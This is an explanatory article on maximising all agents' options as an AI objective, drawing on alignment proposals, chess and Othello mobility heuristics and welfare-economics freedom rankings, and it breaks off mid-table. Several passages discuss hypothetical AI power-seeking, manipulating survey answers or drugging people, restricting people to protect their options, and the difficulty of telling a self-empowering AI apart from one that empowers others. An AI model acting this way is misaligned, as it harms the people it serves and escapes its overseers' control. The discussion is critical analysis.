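# Maximising the opportunities available to all agents as an objective for AI

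## The proposal and why it attracts people

Maximising the opportunities available to all agents is a proposed objective for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system with this objective would favour the actions that leave the most options open to all the agents they affect, without needing to know which of those options anyone wants. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act in line with human interests, and its supporters offer it as an alternative to teaching machines what people value.

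*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot chef cooking in a university dormitory kitchen that students will use after it. The robot and the students are all agents, meaning that they choose between actions. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) similarly defines an agent as any entity that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals, so a company or a cat could also qualify. The state of the kitchen is a complete description of it at one moment, including how much milk is left, which pans are dirty and who is standing at the stove. An option is something an agent could do or bring about from that state, even if the agent never does. A student's opportunity set, or menu, is all of her options.

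If the robot finishes the milk, the next student to come in loses the option of tea with milk. How much this matters depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead over which options are measured. The student can't have tea with milk within five minutes, but can within an hour by walking to the shop. The robot's objective is the quantity that its designers build or train it to maximise, and the proposal amounts to including other agents' options in that quantity.

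### Whose options?

People confuse three objectives that would produce very different robots. A robot that maximised its own options would hoard the milk and keep the stove free for itself. One that maximised only the options of its user, Alice, would clear the stove before she came home, and its objective would give it no reason to leave Bob's half-cooked rice alone. If the robot maximised everyone's options, Bob's would count too, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh them against Alice's.

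Alamdari and colleagues come closest to a research version of the all-agents idea. Their robot earns an ordinary reward, $r_1$, for its own task. When it finishes and leaves the kitchen in some final state $s'$, it also earns a bonus for what other people can still start doing there:

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{I} P(I)\,\mathbb{1}[s' \in I]$$

Each $I$ is the set of states from which somebody could begin a particular task, such as frying an egg. $P(I)$ is the probability that somebody attempts this task next, and the last factor is 1 if the task can begin from the final state and 0 otherwise. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which Alamdari and colleagues call "caring coefficients", set how much the robot's own task and other people's options count. The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that arrive later.

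Suppose there are four equally likely tasks, with $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 8$ and no discounting. The robot gets a bonus of 8 if the kitchen permits all four tasks, and 6 if the milk is gone and only three are possible. It will therefore use up the milk only if doing so adds more than 2 points to its own reward. Because the tasks are equally likely, the bonus depends only on how many of them people can still start.

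### From a maxim to a machine objective

The idea is older than AI alignment. Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese physicist, helped found cybernetics, the study of systems whose actions feed back on them through what they sense. In his lecture *On Constructing a Reality*, von Foerster (1973) spoke almost entirely about perception, arguing that we invent the environment we perceive. He concluded from this that people are responsible for how they act, and in the closing lines he gave an "ethical imperative": "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He did not explain there whose choices he meant or how to count them.

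Von Foerster later became uneasy about wording the principle as a command. *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991) separates moral codes, which tell other people "Thou shalt", from ethics, in which a person can only say "I shall". On that view, an imperative addressed to everybody belongs with moral codes. His preferred form, given in *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (von Foerster, 1995), begins "I always act". The change matters for AI because a rule that a person adopts for himself differs from a rule that engineers install in a machine which then acts on millions of others.

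Paul Pangaro, a designer who knew von Foerster, recalls in *Invitation to Recursioning* that von Foerster disliked the word "options" because it suggested a large number of arbitrary variations, when he wanted a considered set of viable alternatives. Others have interpreted his maxim differently. The Open University's teaching material presents it as a commitment to act in ways that do not limit what others can do. *Undeciding the Decidable* offers a reading in which the aim is to have more decisions to make, which is different from having more possibilities to pick from.

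In 2020 Hannes Hornischer and three colleagues turned the maxim into a computational principle, Future State Maximization, under which an agent acts to keep as many future states as possible within reach. The replies were mixed. Dodig-Crnkovic, in *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative*, objected that having many choices provides no criteria for judging which are good, and that for von Foerster those criteria come from dialogue between people. *The relationship of future state maximization and von Foerster's ethical imperative* draws on research into empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, and disputes the grouping of several distinct principles under one name.

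Most statements of the all-agents version for AI are forum posts. The fullest argument for maximising other people's options is Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI alignment takes place. It argues that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". In 2023 another contributor to the forum suggested a utilitarianism that counts the meaningfully different choices open to humans and other beings, instead of their happiness. *Optimizing for Agency?* (2024), posted as a question, states the all-agents version most plainly. It describes an AI that helps each person do whatever they want, up to the point where it would reduce what others can do. The post also sketches the strange world that might result and questions parts of it. *Ethophysics* (Usk, 2026), a draft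 preprint, is more ambitious and defines ethics itself as the density of future possibilities available to all agents.

None of these is an experiment. They are arguments, and three of them do most of the work.

### Not needing to know what people value

Anyone who builds an AI to serve people has to specify what serving them means, and the usual candidates all have faults. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that instructions, intentions and preferences can each be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. The option-based argument is meant to avoid the difficulty of specifying what people want. It has three premises: values are hard to discover and state, an AI can work out what is possible for a person without knowing what she values, and a person with more options will choose what suits her.

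The middle premise is the doubtful one. A drawer with fifty teaspoons gives a student fifty different spoons to pick up, while a working oven gives her one more appliance to switch on, so a simple count of options ranks the spoons higher. Anyone who thinks the oven matters more is relying on some idea of what people do in kitchens. A reader of the 2023 post made this objection, saying that we need a notion of human preference to tell which choices are meaningful. The formula for the robot chef depends on human preference in the same way, through the term $P(I)$. If the designers make all the probabilities equal, the count depends entirely on how they listed the tasks. To make the probabilities realistic, they have to forecast what the students will want to do.

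The argument probably shows only that an AI that protects people's options needs to know less about their values than one that pursues those values directly, which is a weaker conclusion than its supporters sometimes draw. The AI still needs to know roughly what sort of thing matters to people, but not what a particular person wants for dinner.

### Options serve almost any goal

The second argument uses instrumental convergence, a claim that alignment researchers normally cite as a warning. The claim is that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and open options, because those means help with nearly any goal. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) traces it to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts a standard illustration from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined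 an AI that bears nobody ill will but turns the whole Earth into computing equipment to maximise its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture.

Supporters of the proposal apply the same reasoning to people. If money, health, knowledge and free time are useful for nearly any goal, an AI that gives them to a person helps her with whatever goal she has. The premises are that different goals really do converge on the same resources, that this holds for human goals as well as machine goals, and that what helps with most goals is a good enough stand-in for what helps with hers.

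Cannell puts this in mathematical form in a reply to a critic. Let $V(w_t)$ be how much a person values the state of the world at time $t$, let $P(w_t)$ be how much power she has in that state, and let $f$ be a planner that turns a scoring rule into a plan. A discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the weight of each later step. Cannell then writes that, for a wide class of values,

$$\lim_{\beta \to 1} f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t V(w_t)\Big)$$

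For someone patient enough, the best plan for gaining power is nearly the same as the best plan for getting what she values. With $\beta$ at 0.99, something fifty steps away keeps about 60% of its weight, so it makes sense to spend a long time preparing for it. With $\beta$ at 0.9, it keeps about half of one per cent, and preparation is mostly wasted. Cannell appeals to existing convergence theorems and thinks that the range of patience they cover "seems to include or overlap" the human range. He also concedes that people die, which limits how patient they can sensibly be.

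Charlie Steiner raised a further problem in a comment under the post. Options are useful because people eventually use them, and using one normally closes others. An AI that aimed only to enlarge a person's options would have her accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell accepts much of this. Someone who spends $100 on a good meal gives up a little long-term power for a short-term pleasure, and an AI maximising only her power would always advise against it. He would have the AI learn people's short-term wants in the ordinary way and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why the title contains the word "almost". This is sensible, but it brings back some of the value learning that the proposal was meant to avoid, and somebody has to choose where the short term ends.

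### Leaving room for values to change

People's values have changed a great deal over the centuries and will presumably go on changing. A powerful AI that competently pursued a fixed model of today's values could make them permanent, even though they are neither final nor fully known. The argument from change is that options, by contrast, stay useful when values shift. Cannell adds that a model of what people want is slightly wrong at the start and its errors compound the further ahead the AI plans, whereas power remains useful to people whose wants nobody can yet predict.

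One commenter replied that the values least connected to power are also the ones people most want to carry forward. These values determine whether the far future contains a varied society or something nobody would recognise as worth having. An AI that lets them decline because they do not widen anyone's options is not neutral between values. Cannell's own answers give this objection some support. Asked about sex and reproduction, he grants that an AI which aimed to empower a narrowly defined group of existing people "may seek to end reproduction", though he expects the tendency to fade as the group widens to humanity in general. He also grants that an AI would eventually want to alter some aspects of people's minds, and trusts instrumental convergence to keep the changes in those people's long-term interest.

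An objective based on options is less rigid than a fixed list of values, but it is not neutral, because it favours people who keep their options open over people who make binding commitments, such as vows.

### Watching behaviour, or asking how free people feel

The main rival approach is to learn what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers from a person's actions the goals that would make those actions reasonable. Suppose a student would rather cook, but microwaves noodles every night because her robot's pans occupy the stove. A robot that learns from her behaviour would conclude that she likes noodles and start buying them. A robot that counts her options would move the pans without inferring her preferences, because clearing the stove lets her fry and boil food.

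Learning from behaviour can also work better than counting options. If the student really loves noodles and the shop is about to run out, the robot that watched her will buy the last packet. The one that counts options may have no reason to prefer noodles to anything else in the shop, because its method ignores the fact that she has already made up her mind. Still, learning from behaviour goes wrong when behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, often because they had few options.

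In *Freedom Is All We Need*, Leo Glisic defines freedom as the extent to which a person can exercise their values. Glisic conjectures that the feeling of freedom sums up those values better than any list a person could write. Each human would have a freedom score between 0 and 1, perhaps based on answering "How free do you feel?" on a scale of 1 to 10, and a superintelligent AI would maximise the total, adjusted for population size. Older people's scores would count for more, up to a plateau. People might also divide 100 points among their values to give the AI some idea of what to work on.

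Glisic's own example shows how this differs from counting options. He is not allowed to rob his neighbour, but he doesn't feel less free, because he has no wish to. The ban would lower a count of his options but not his freedom score. For the same reason, the score avoids the problem of the fifty teaspoons, which nobody would miss. But it does so by letting people's values back in through their feelings, which can be manipulated. Glisic recognises that the AI might persuade people that they are free, drug them, fit them with brain implants, or tamper with the survey. He would like an objective for which tricking people takes more effort than actually making them freer. He also adds rules against lying and harmful means, but admits that an AI might find ways around those too. A commenter pointed out that people asked how free they feel may instead report how satisfied they are.

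Measuring people's options instead of their feelings makes it harder for an AI to score well by drugging them, since a drugged student who feels wonderful still cannot reach the stove. This advantage depends on someone being able to count the options.

### Measurement and control

The proposal leaves open how to count opportunities. Usk's draft uses a measure that looks reasonable, scoring a state by the fraction of its immediate successors that go on branching into further possibilities. A state with ten successors, nine of which go on branching, scores 0.9, while a state with a single successor that goes on branching scores 1. The state with one way forward therefore scores higher than the state with nine, even though the theory is meant to increase the number of ways forward. The all-agents version also needs a list of agents. *Optimizing for Agency?* includes fish, and Usk includes bacteria.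 Asked about animals, aliens and the dead, Cannell answers "Maybe yes", depending on how broadly the AI recognises agency.

The other open question is whether an AI that maximised everyone's options would end up controlling the people it serves. An example from Alamdari and colleagues shows how this can begin. Alice has a garden on the shortest path to an exit, and she loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. If the AI gives her no weight, it tramples them, and if it gives her a weight of 1, it walks around. At a weight of 10, the flowers are worth 200 points to the AI, so it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way round too. The example measures rewards rather than options, but an AI that protects options would also have to decide whose to restrict when one person's freedom conflicts with another's.

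It would also need the means to enforce the decision, and this need for power complicates Cannell's optimism. He argues that an AI which empowers others would be nearly the same machine as one which empowers itself. Both need a model of the world that includes themselves and other agents, and a way to estimate power. The designer only has to change whose power the AI estimates. But by the same reasoning, both machines would begin by gathering power for themselves, since power would also help an AI empower others. Cannell calls this "probably bad news", because people would find it very difficult to tell from an AI's words or actions which of the two they had built. He hopes that tests in sealed simulations and tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings would reveal the difference before the AI had gathered enough power for it to matter.

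## Counting available moves in board games

Options are easiest to count in board games, where the rules define what each player may do. A player's mobility is the number of legal moves she has in a position. Chess programs can rarely calculate to the end of a game, so they look some moves ahead, score the positions they reach, and play towards the best score they can force. They have long used mobility in this scoring.

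### Why more moves are a good sign

A player choosing from thirty moves is more likely to find a good one than a player choosing from three. An experiment by Beal and Smith (1994) suggests that this is not the only reason the number of available moves matters. They had a chess program score positions with random numbers, which contain no information about chess. The program played at random when it looked one move ahead, but its play grew rapidly stronger as it looked further.

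Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, offer an explanation based on mobility. The search assumes that the program will pick the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will pick the lowest. Suppose the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. The lowest of $n$ such numbers averages $1/(n+1)$, so a position where the opponent has two replies is worth about 0.33 to the program on average, and one with nine replies is worth 0.1. The highest of $n$ averages $n/(n+1)$, so the program also scores better when it has more moves of its own. It therefore tends to choose moves that widen its own choice and narrow its opponent's, without being programmed to. Levene and Fenner prove a version of this for simplified games. To explain why the program also plays better, they have to assume that having more moves is an advantage in the game concerned.

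### Shannon's price for a move

The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, put a number on that assumption. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, scored a position from White's side as follows:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

$\Delta$ means White's number minus Black's, so $\Delta R$ is 1 if White has one more rook. $K$, $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ are pawns with three kinds of weakness, and $M$ is mobility. A king counts for 200, more than everything else together, to represent checkmate, the inescapable attack on the king that wins the game. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough estimates.

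Shannon's scoring gives 0.1 points for each legal move and 5 for a rook, so a player who has lost a rook needs 50 more legal moves than her opponent to make up for it. Shannon cites counts from master games in which a player typically has about 30 legal moves to choose from until the game is nearly over. Even if she had 30 moves and her opponent had none, she would gain only 3 points. An ordinary lead of five or six moves is worth about half a pawn. Mobility can separate positions with equal material, but a program that gave it much more weight would give up pieces it needs to win. At a full point per move, for example, it would give up a rook to come out six moves ahead.

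### How well mobility predicts winning

The psychiatrist Eliot Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, first counted the moves available to each player in 78 master games that one side had won by the 40th move. Both players' counts rose as they brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. On average the winners had more moves than the losers, and their lead grew as the game went on.

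Slater then took 380 games in which neither side had won material by the 20th move. He measured White's results as wins minus losses, divided by the number of games, and compared them with White's lead in mobility, $M$, scaled to lie between −1 and +1. The points fell close to a straight line:

$$f = 0.086 + 1.658\,M$$

With equal mobility, White won about nine more games per hundred than Black. Slater may have calculated $M$ by dividing the difference in moves by the two players' total, which would give it the right range. If so, and if the players had about 60 moves between them, a lead of nine moves improved White's results by roughly 0.25. An extra pawn was worth about 0.24 on the same scale, so Shannon's guess that ten moves are worth a pawn was a good one.

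Mobility was still a weak guide to individual games. Slater measured errors in points, apparently counting one for mistaking a win for a draw and two for mistaking a win for a loss. Random guessing produced 89 points of error per hundred games. Ranking the games by mobility reduced this to 63, and ranking them by mobility and material together reduced it to 55. Slater called the efficiency "rather low".

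Slater thought that a computer might play tolerable chess by maximising its lead in mobility after dealing with immediate threats. MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing, in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, were sceptical for different reasons. Alan Turing accepted that mobility was a useful measure of who stood better, but didn't think this meant a player should try to maximise it. He compared this to studying the laundry of men in various positions and concluding that the way to get ahead was to have a lot of shirts washed. Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of advantage. This supports his case but doesn't settle it, because an early sign of success need not be its cause. The same doubt applies to the proposal that AI should maximise the opportunities available to all agents. People whose lives go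 well may have many options, but it doesn't follow that giving people more options makes their lives go well.

### Othello and unfamiliar games

Mobility matters more in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any enemy discs they trap in a line. The player with the most discs at the end wins. Rosenbloom's *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* describes Iago, a program that won all eight of its games at a tournament in January 1981. One opponent, The Moor, led Iago by 32 discs to 2 after thirty moves and lost 51 to 13. Despite its lead, The Moor had few moves left, so Iago could force it to make bad ones.

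Iago's score for current mobility was

$$1000 \times \frac{p-o}{p+o+2}$$

where $p$ and $o$ are weighted counts of the moves open to Iago and to its opponent. A lead of 4 to 1 scores 428, while a lead of 15 to 11 scores only 142, although it is larger by one move. Rosenbloom judged that a lead matters more when the other player is running out of choices. Even here, mobility was one term among several. At move 30 its coefficient was 105, compared with 499 for the strength of a player's position along the edges of the board.

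General game playing comes closer to the situation of an AI that does not know what people want. A program receives the rules of a game it has never seen and has a few minutes or hours to work out how to judge positions. *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) describes a program that estimates payoff and "control". Payoff is how well a position meets the game's stated goal. Control is the number of moves available to the player minus the number available to the opponents, divided by the largest total found in sample positions. The program gives more weight to payoff as the end of the game approaches.

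In chess, the program found no useful way to estimate payoff early on, so it scored positions by control alone. It calculated how much each type of piece adds to control: 0.097 for a queen, 0.092 for a rook, 0.042 for a bishop, 0.039 for a knight and 0.004 for a pawn. This is close to the order that chess players use, which suggests that much of a piece's value lies in the moves it provides. However, the pawn's value is far too low. A rook comes out as worth 23 pawns instead of five, probably because pawns move so little and are valuable mainly because they can become queens if they cross the board.

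Clune's program won every chess game against a version with a deliberately simple scoring rule that he admits was poor for chess. In Othello, the program found no stable way to estimate control and won three-quarters of the points without it. The lecturer in *Heuristic Search (pt 2)*, part of a course on general game playing, warns that no such rule of thumb works in every game, and teaches mobility alongside its opposite, "focus". In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv replace the count of moves with empowerment, which can also handle chance and hidden information.

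All these programs can at least read in the rules what counts as winning. An AI that serves people has no such rulebook.

### Where the count goes wrong

A count of moves includes the bad ones. In one game Iago had eleven legal moves, seven of which gave away a corner, the most valuable kind of square. Its score for the position stayed positive until its search reached the point where it would have to play one of those seven. It won only because its opponent blundered on the second-to-last move. Chessprogramming wiki's *Mobility* describes a partial remedy, "safe mobility", which counts only the squares a piece can move to without exposing itself to capture. This measure is better because it takes some account of which moves are worth having, unlike the count that ranked fifty teaspoons above an oven.

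Sometimes every available move makes things worse, which chess players call zugzwang. Suppose White has a king on f6 and a pawn on e7, one step from becoming a queen, while Black has only a king on e8. It is Black's turn, and the only legal move is king to d7. White's king then goes to f7, the pawn becomes a queen and White wins. If Black could pass, White would have to abandon the pawn or move the king to e6, and either would draw the game.

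With White's king on e6, Black has no legal move but is not in check. This is stalemate, which is a draw, so Black does better here than in the position where it has one legal move and loses.

Shannon proved that if players could pass, White could always get at least a draw from the starting position. White would play a winning first move if there was one, and otherwise pass. After a pass, Black would face the mirror image of the same position and so have no winning move either. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary chess, where passing is illegal.

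Forcing lines cause a different problem. Shannon mentions a game in which White moves pawns to f3 and g4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and Black's queen then gives checkmate from h4. Just before the final move, White has 20 legal moves, as many as at the start, and Black has 30. The mobility term gives Black only a one-pawn lead, although Black is about to win. Shannon proposed working through captures, checks and other threats first, and applying the formula only once the position was quiet. In the discussion of Slater's paper, the statistician I. J. Good similarly said that mobility might be enough for judging strategy but not for forced sequences of moves.

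### When programs learned to judge positions

Programmers spent decades refining such scores by hand. The chess program Stockfish used many such terms, including mobility. In 2020 its developers added a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of more than 80 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to score about 61% against the older version. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023. In a message reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they described it as roughly a quarter of the code and "unimportant for the engine's strength". A forum post, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, puts the gap between the two methods at about 250 points, which corresponds to a score of about 81%. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained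 up to 44 points over version 18.

The network takes in basic facts such as where the pieces stand, without a separate count of moves. It may have learned something like mobility, but only so far as this improved its evaluation of positions. Programmers counted moves as a substitute for knowing which positions win, and dropped the count when they had something better. They could do so because chess games end in undisputed results. Human lives have no comparable record of results, which is a reason to fall back on counting people's options but also makes it hard to tell whether the count is working.

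### Adding the other side's moves

Shannon, Slater, Rosenbloom and Clune all subtract the opponent's available moves from the player's own, whereas an AI that maximised everybody's options would add the two. Slater speculated that in many contests, "from draughts to war", advantage lies in creating a difference in mobility.

An exchange on LessWrong turned on this distinction. One commenter proposed increasing your freedom of action as the main rule of strategy in chess and in life, and described it as maximising expected utility with every outcome worth 1. Another pointed out that this would make all actions equally good, since the probabilities of the outcomes always add up to 1:

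$$\sum_i p_i \times 1 = 1$$

The first commenter conceded the point and kept the rule only as a useful heuristic. Someone also replied that chess is adversarial, so taking away your opponent's freedom helps you as much as increasing your own. They also expected serious exceptions to the rule in life.

The random scores from Beal and Smith's experiment help show when a player should subtract another agent's options. An opponent with nine replies picks the lowest score, which averages 0.1. A partner who wants the same result as you picks the highest, which averages 0.9, so you gain from giving her more choice. A stranger whose aims are unrelated to yours leaves you with 0.5 on average, however many options she has. A self-interested player should therefore subtract an opponent's options, add a partner's and ignore a stranger's. The reason to add strangers' options has to be that their aims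 matter too, not that mobility succeeds in games.

Suppose that a chess program nevertheless maximised the sum, and had to choose between these three moves:

| Move | Its own moves afterwards | Opponent's moves afterwards | Difference | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quiet move | 32 | 30 | 2 | 62 |
| Capture of a rook | 32 | 22 | 10 | 54 |
| Check to the king | 31 | 3 | 28 | 34 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. Maximising the difference favours the check, even if the check achieves nothing, while maximising the sum favours the quiet move. A program that maximised the sum would usually avoid captures, because a captured piece has no more moves. It might make an exception where a capture let pawns get past each other and become queens, which can each have up to 27 moves. It would never give checkmate, since that would end the game and leave both players with no moves.

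If it looked far enough ahead, the program would also try to delay a draw. A chess game can end in a draw when fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so the program would save its pawn moves and unavoidable captures and use one just before each time the limit was reached. Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves, while a typical game lasts about 40.

The opponent would still want to win. Each capture she made would lower the total, and checkmate would reduce it to zero. A program that looked only one move ahead might leave her free to attack. One that looked further ahead would have a reason to pin down her attacking pieces and close off their lines, giving up some of her moves now to keep more moves on the board later. It would restrict her and keep her from winning in order to protect a total that included her own options.

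## Counting the items on a menu: a theorem from welfare economics

A game's rules list the available moves, and its result shows whether having more of them helped. Welfare economists, who judge policies by how well they serve people, have tried to compare people's freedom of choice without such rules or results. They treat an opportunity set, or menu, as a list of options from which a person can pick exactly one. Pattanaik and Xu's *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) proposed three axioms, or basic requirements, for ranking menus by the freedom they offer. None of the axioms mentions the number of options, but the paper proved that ranking menus by that number is the only way to satisfy all three.

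### The axioms

Let $X$ be a finite list of everything that could appear on a menu, and let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be menus drawn from it. $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$, $A \succ B$ means that $A$ offers more, and $A \sim B$ means that they offer the same amount. The ranking has to be transitive, so if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.

The no-choice axiom treats all menus with one item as equal. Someone who can only take the bus has no choice, and neither does someone who can only take the train:

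$$\{x\} \sim \{y\} \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

Under the monotonicity axiom, two different items offer more freedom than one of them alone:

$$\{x, y\} \succ \{x\} \quad \text{for all } x \neq y$$

Under the independence axiom, adding the same new item to two menus does not change their order. For any $x$ that is on neither menu,

$$A \succsim B \iff A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$$

The theorem is that a transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms if and only if

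$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \geq |B|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of items on menu $A$.

The theorem ranks menus by the number of items on them but doesn't determine how much better one menu is than another, so two AIs that follow its ranking can still choose differently under uncertainty. Suppose an AI can give someone a menu of four items, or toss a coin that will leave her with either one item or eight. The toss gives her 4.5 items on average, so an AI that maximised the expected count would toss the coin. An AI that used the logarithm of the count, as information measures do, would choose the four-item menu, because that menu is worth 2 bits and the toss is worth 1.5 on average.

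### Why only counting works

The proof starts with small menus and builds up to larger ones. For example, the menus {train, walk} and {bus, bicycle} share no items. By the no-choice axiom, {train} ranks equally with {bus}, and adding a bicycle to both gives {train, bicycle} ~ {bus, bicycle}. By the same axiom, {walk} ranks equally with {bicycle}, and adding a train to both gives {train, walk} ~ {train, bicycle}. Both original menus rank equally with {train, bicycle}, so they rank equally with each other.

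The general argument is by induction. Suppose all menus with $n$ items are equal, and take two menus, $A$ and $B$, with $n+1$ items each. If they share an item, remove it from both. The remaining menus have $n$ items and are equal, so by independence they stay equal when the shared item is added back. If the menus share nothing, swap one item of $B$ for an item of $A$. The resulting menu shares an item with each of the originals, so it is equal to both, and they are equal to each other. Since all one-item menus are equal, the same is true of all two-item menus, then of all three-item menus, and so on.

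We still have to show that a larger menu ranks above a smaller one. If $A$ is larger than $B$, some part $F$ of $A$ has as many items as $B$, so $F \sim B$. Let $f$ be an item in $F$ and $g$ one of the items left over. By monotonicity, $\{f, g\} \succ \{f\}$. Adding the rest of $F$ to both sides gives $F \cup \{g\} \succ F$. Repeating this for each leftover item gives $A \succ F$, and therefore $A \succ B$.

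### The second bus

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" and did not offer the theorem as a recommendation. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they saw their result as a kind of impossibility theorem, in the sense that if plausible axioms force us to count, at least one of them must be wrong.

Pattanaik and Xu suspected that the independence axiom was at fault. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only by blue bus, so their menus offer equal freedom. A bus company now gives both of them a red bus on the blue bus's route. By independence, {train, red bus} still offers the same freedom as {blue bus, red bus}, although the first person can now choose between two ways of travelling and the second can choose only the colour of the bus. Pattanaik and Xu's example was the same, but with cars instead of buses.

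The example also casts some doubt on monotonicity, which implies that the red bus gave the second person more freedom. An AI that maximised the number of transport options could raise its score by painting half the buses a different colour.

Not everyone accepts the objection. Van Hees notes that the philosopher Ian Carter argues against making freedom depend on how diverse the options are. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) still uses the axioms, adapting them to measure people's freedom under different collective decision rules, and offers what it calls a partial answer to the problem of similar options.

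### Three dreadful options

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, attacked the no-choice axiom. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) quotes his example, in which he wants to go home on foot. In one case he may only hop on one leg, and in the other he may only walk normally. Sen thought it absurd to say that he is equally free in both cases. A similar argument works against monotonicity, because someone who can already walk home gains little from permission to hop.

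Sen also compared three good options with three dreadful ones, which a count ranks as equal. This follows from the no-choice axiom, because the proof begins by treating every dreadful option as equal to every good one. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) gives a starker example, in which one option guarantees good nutrition and basic liberties while the other may mean starvation and severe restrictions.

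Klemisch-Ahlert shows what becomes possible without the no-choice axiom. Each option $x$ can have its own positive weight $\alpha(x)$, and the menu with the larger total wins:

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_{x \in A} \alpha(x) \geq \sum_{x \in B} \alpha(x)$$

If a good option weighs 1 and a dreadful one 0.1, Sen's menu of three good options scores 3 and his menu of three dreadful ones scores 0.3, but a menu of 31 dreadful options would score 3.1. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the two remaining axioms do little to narrow the choice. Klemisch-Ahlert proves that all possible weightings rank two menus the same way only when one menu contains everything on the other.

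Van Hees defends ignoring preferences by distinguishing how much freedom a person has from how valuable that freedom is. He argues that preferences matter only to its value. On this view, the person who may only hop has as much freedom of choice as the person who may only walk, but the hopper's freedom is worth less to her. This is a coherent way to define freedom, but it doesn't help the proposal to maximise everyone's options, because an AI should presumably provide freedom that is worth having.

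### Counting what a reasonable person might choose

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had tackled the problem in 1982. They called an option significant if some reasonable person in the chooser's position would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. They then considered two principles: adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. Both sound sensible, but they proved that the two principles conflict with the no-choice axiom, which they had proposed years before Pattanaik and Xu. If every reasonable person would rather walk than hop, then

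$$\{\text{walk}, \text{hop}\} \succ \{\text{hop}\} \sim \{\text{walk}\} \sim \{\text{walk}, \text{hop}\}$$

Walking is a significant addition to a menu containing only hopping, the two one-item menus offer equal freedom, and hopping is an insignificant addition to a menu containing only walking. Together, these judgements imply that the menu containing both offers more freedom than itself, which is a contradiction.

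In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu tried counting only the options that at least one reasonable person would rank first on the menu. The simplest version of this rule, as Barberà and colleagues define it, doesn't solve Sen's problem, because all three dreadful options still count if each is the least bad in some reasonable person's eyes. The count can also fall when a menu improves. Suppose the menu is a bus, a bicycle and a walk, and each is somebody's favourite. If the city adds a free taxi that everyone prefers to all three, the count falls from three to one.

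When comparing two menus, a second version also excludes an option if every reasonable person would prefer something on the other menu. The good options then beat the dreadful ones by 3 to 0, and the menu with the taxi beats the menu without it by 1 to 0. Neither version solves the bus problem, because both buses count if some reasonable people prefer the red one and others prefer the blue one.

Both versions need a list of reasonable preferences. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses a related rule to show how much the value of a menu depends on this list. If the list contains a single preference, a menu is worth only as much as its best item. If it contains every possible preference, including preferring hopping to walking, the rule becomes plain counting. Counting therefore assumes that somebody might have any of these preferences.

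### Counting what would be missed

In 1996, Clemens Puppe proposed calling an option essential if removing it would reduce the freedom a menu offers. He assumed that every menu has at least one essential option, and considered the principle that a menu offers exactly as much freedom as its essential options alone. This handles both objections if we first decide that losing hopping or a second bus would not reduce freedom. But the definition of an essential option relies on a ranking of menus by freedom, which is what we were trying to construct.

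The idea can also produce a ranking that goes round in circles. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, compare two menus by pooling them, finding the essential options in the pool and counting how many each menu contains. They show the problem with six abstract options, which could stand for a free taxi, three bus routes, a bicycle and a walk. Suppose everyone prefers the taxi to any bus, each bus route is somebody's favourite after the taxi, and some people like cycling or walking best. If an option is essential when it is somebody's favourite in the pool, the results are as follows:

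| Comparison | Essential options on each side |
|---|---:|
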